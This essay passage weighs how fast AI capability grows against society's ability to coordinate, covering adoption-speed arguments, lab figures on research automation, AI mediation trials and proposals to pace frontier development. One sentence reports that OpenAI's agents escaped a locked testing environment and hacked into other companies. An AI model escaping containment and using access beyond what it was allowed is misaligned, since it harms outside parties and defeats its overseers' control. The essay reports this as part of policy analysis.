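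The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change, because people have to use a technology before it can transform anything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes four stages, which are inventing a method, such as a language model, building products with it, early adoption, and the longer process of adapting to it. American factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals have good reason to adopt AI slowly. A widely sold program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

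If this is right, the two rates are coupled. A hospital can't put a powerful system in charge of patients until someone has tested it, trained the staff and settled who is liable for mistakes. The capability society actually uses then can't get far ahead of the institutions that govern it.

The link is much weaker for people who don't ask permission, such as the operator who attacked hundreds of organisations through a print-management server. Even a careful company can lose control of a system it hasn't released. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

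*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It adds that defenders can't safely slow down while attackers speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the last point, since they want to make society more resilient by helping defenders adopt AI. Their argument gives good reason to expect slow change in hospitals and schools, but less reason to expect it in crime or in AI companies, which can adopt their own inventions at once.

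### What the AI companies measured

AI research is therefore the best place to look for an early acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at programming the systems that run finished models, where they succeeded only a quarter of the time.

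Doubling in seven months is fast, but research doesn't speed up in proportion. Suppose agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and nobody had to check it. The other 54 per cent would take as long as before, so research would go less than twice as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90 per cent of the work.

Other measures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers shipped, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because engineers can write more of it without learning more.

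In October, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in AI capability, Decrypt reported. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusual strength of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

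These two statements may both be true. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate, and AI could be supplying it. AI would then be a major cause of progress without speeding it up. Or the situation may have changed between October and late November, when Google was releasing models unusually quickly. An interview can't settle which explanation is right, and the number of releases doesn't measure how much better each model is.

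The futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical of the fastest forecasts. Forecasters often extrapolate an AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap grew between June and October. This is evidence against forecasts that AI will soon complete year-long projects alone. It is weaker evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, which doesn't depend on a particular year and holds even if current trends slow a great deal.

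AI is already increasing the amount of research people can do, but the figures, which come from the companies that sell the technology, don't yet show anything close to a century of progress in a decade. No comparable series exists for coordination.

### Machines that help people agree

Trials of AI mediation come closest to measuring coordination. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain, and published the results in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the group might endorse, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one by a voting rule. Members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

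Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. People who only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, didn't move closer together in this way. But the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Nobody had to give anything up to keep the agreement, and the trial didn't test whether people would keep it.

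Taiwan has gone further. In 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 people about fraudulent online adverts, many of which used fake videos of celebrities. About 450 people then discussed possible rules in small video groups, with AI helping to moderate and summarise. Later that year parliament passed a law that made platforms responsible for checking who pays for adverts. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, co-wrote *Plurality* (2024), which argues that technology can help people cooperate across their differences. The case is encouraging because it ended in an enforceable law, but there was no comparison group, and a government facing angry fraud victims might have acted anyway.

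Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, offers a more ambitious idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), which builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle many conflicts by paying one another if bargaining is cheap. For example, a concert might earn its organiser £20,000 and cost each of 1,000 neighbours £10 in lost sleep. The organiser could compensate everyone for £10,000 and still profit. But if negotiating costs £15 per neighbour, the total comes to £25,000 and there is no deal. If AI agents negotiated for 10p per neighbour, the total would be £10,100.

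But easier negotiation doesn't stop people from exaggerating their losses. If every neighbour's agent claimed a loss of £25, the deal would collapse even though it could benefit everyone. Bargaining also needs a law that sets who has to pay whom, and a court to enforce the result. Neighbours usually have both, but nuclear powers have neither, so Krier's proposal helps most where coordination is already fairly good.

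AI can do more for rivals who don't trust each other by making cheating easier to detect. Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used AI to find ships in satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 and compared the results with the positions that ships broadcast. About three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels didn't appear in public tracking systems. Not all of these were fishing illegally, and someone still has to send a patrol boat to stop those that were. But easier detection could matter a lot, as it did for the pause agreement in Gan's model.

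All of these tools have a second use. A program that predicts which statement each citizen will endorse can also predict who will oppose the government, and one that finds fishing boats can also find refugees. AI can also use personal information to persuade. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties.

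The tool's effect depends on who can use it and see the results. Paolo and colleagues published their fishing data, so the public could use it to criticise governments as well as fleets. A ruler with sole access to the same kind of system would also gain coordination capacity, but would use it to control others. In the model with two hazards, such progress reduces the risk of chaos but raises the risk of domination.

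### Slowing the faster rate

Others would rather slow capability growth until coordination can catch up. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the world might need time "for society to harden" around new capabilities, Axios reported.

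In September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the AI industry should slow down so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed an outline for American law that included risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside companies, and a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*.

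A fixed wait has little effect while models take a long time to build, but its effect grows as AI speeds up the work. The table assumes that work on each model starts only after the wait for the previous one ends.

| Days to build a model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 28 | 13 | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 3.8 |

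However fast AI becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model during the wait. The rule also doesn't limit how large an advance each generation can be.

Waiting gives evaluators time to find faults and governments time to respond, but it improves coordination only if they use that time well. A slowdown across several countries would also need reliable inspection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes such a slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

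### Who sets the pace?

Critics object that pacing gives power to whoever controls the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and that regulation can change it. But Karpf sees no reason to trust the industry to police itself, because Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more broadly that restricting AI to a few approved developers concentrates power and leaves everyone else less able to defend themselves.

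The November plan addresses some of this. Amodei wants rules set by law rather than by companies, and would let states pass stricter ones in most areas. Companies that followed the rules could still be sued for harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both safeguards but considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate for a company racing to build superintelligence.

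The wait should reduce the leader's advantage at first, since rivals without a much stronger model can continue as before. But it applies only to building the next model, so the leading company could still use its new system for everything else, including making money and influencing politics. The plan would also let the government block risky training, a power it might use to favour its friends. These dangers don't show that pacing must end in domination, but they do call for courts and evaluators who are independent of both the company and the president.

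Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tries to avoid the problem by changing what people build instead of how fast they build it. In the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin calls for *d/acc*, or defensive acceleration, which means deliberately speeding up technologies that favour defence and don't require central control. For example, filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air can protect a building against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified, and they are useless for attacking anyone.

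In the hazard formula, this approach lowers the elasticity of danger with respect to capability. If every 1 per cent of extra capability raises the danger by only half a per cent, capability can grow twice as fast as before without making the world more dangerous. Decentralisation also addresses the risk of domination. But many inventions, such as the AI that found the flaws in Firefox, help both sides, and developers can't always tell in advance which use will prevail.

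In addition to defence, Buterin suggests a "soft pause" as a last resort in a follow-up essay from January 2025. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop unless they received signatures each week from three major international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could pause a rival's chips without pausing their own. This is an ingenious protection against favouritism, but it would let any one of the three bodies threaten to stop all the chips. They could also stop by accident. If each body failed to sign in one week out of 1,000, the chance of an accidental stoppage would be about 14 per cent every year.

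### Governments in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how fast coordination can grow when people feel threatened. On 29 September, nine weeks after the pacing letter, six AI and technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

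The United States and China also moved quickly. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

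The accord took a few months, far less than the 13 years that led to the Montreal Protocol, but the protocol was binding and the accord imposes no comparable obligation. Announcements show that leaders can agree on wording, which is the easiest part of coordination. A channel for reporting incidents doesn't guarantee that either government will report its own.

The voluntary AI safety commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024 give a rough idea of what to expect. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed and found that they earned, on average, about half of the available points. The average score for protecting their models against theft was 17 per cent. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, since firms have reason to keep their security measures secret. An outside auditor would therefore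 be useful, provided that the auditor can publish the results.
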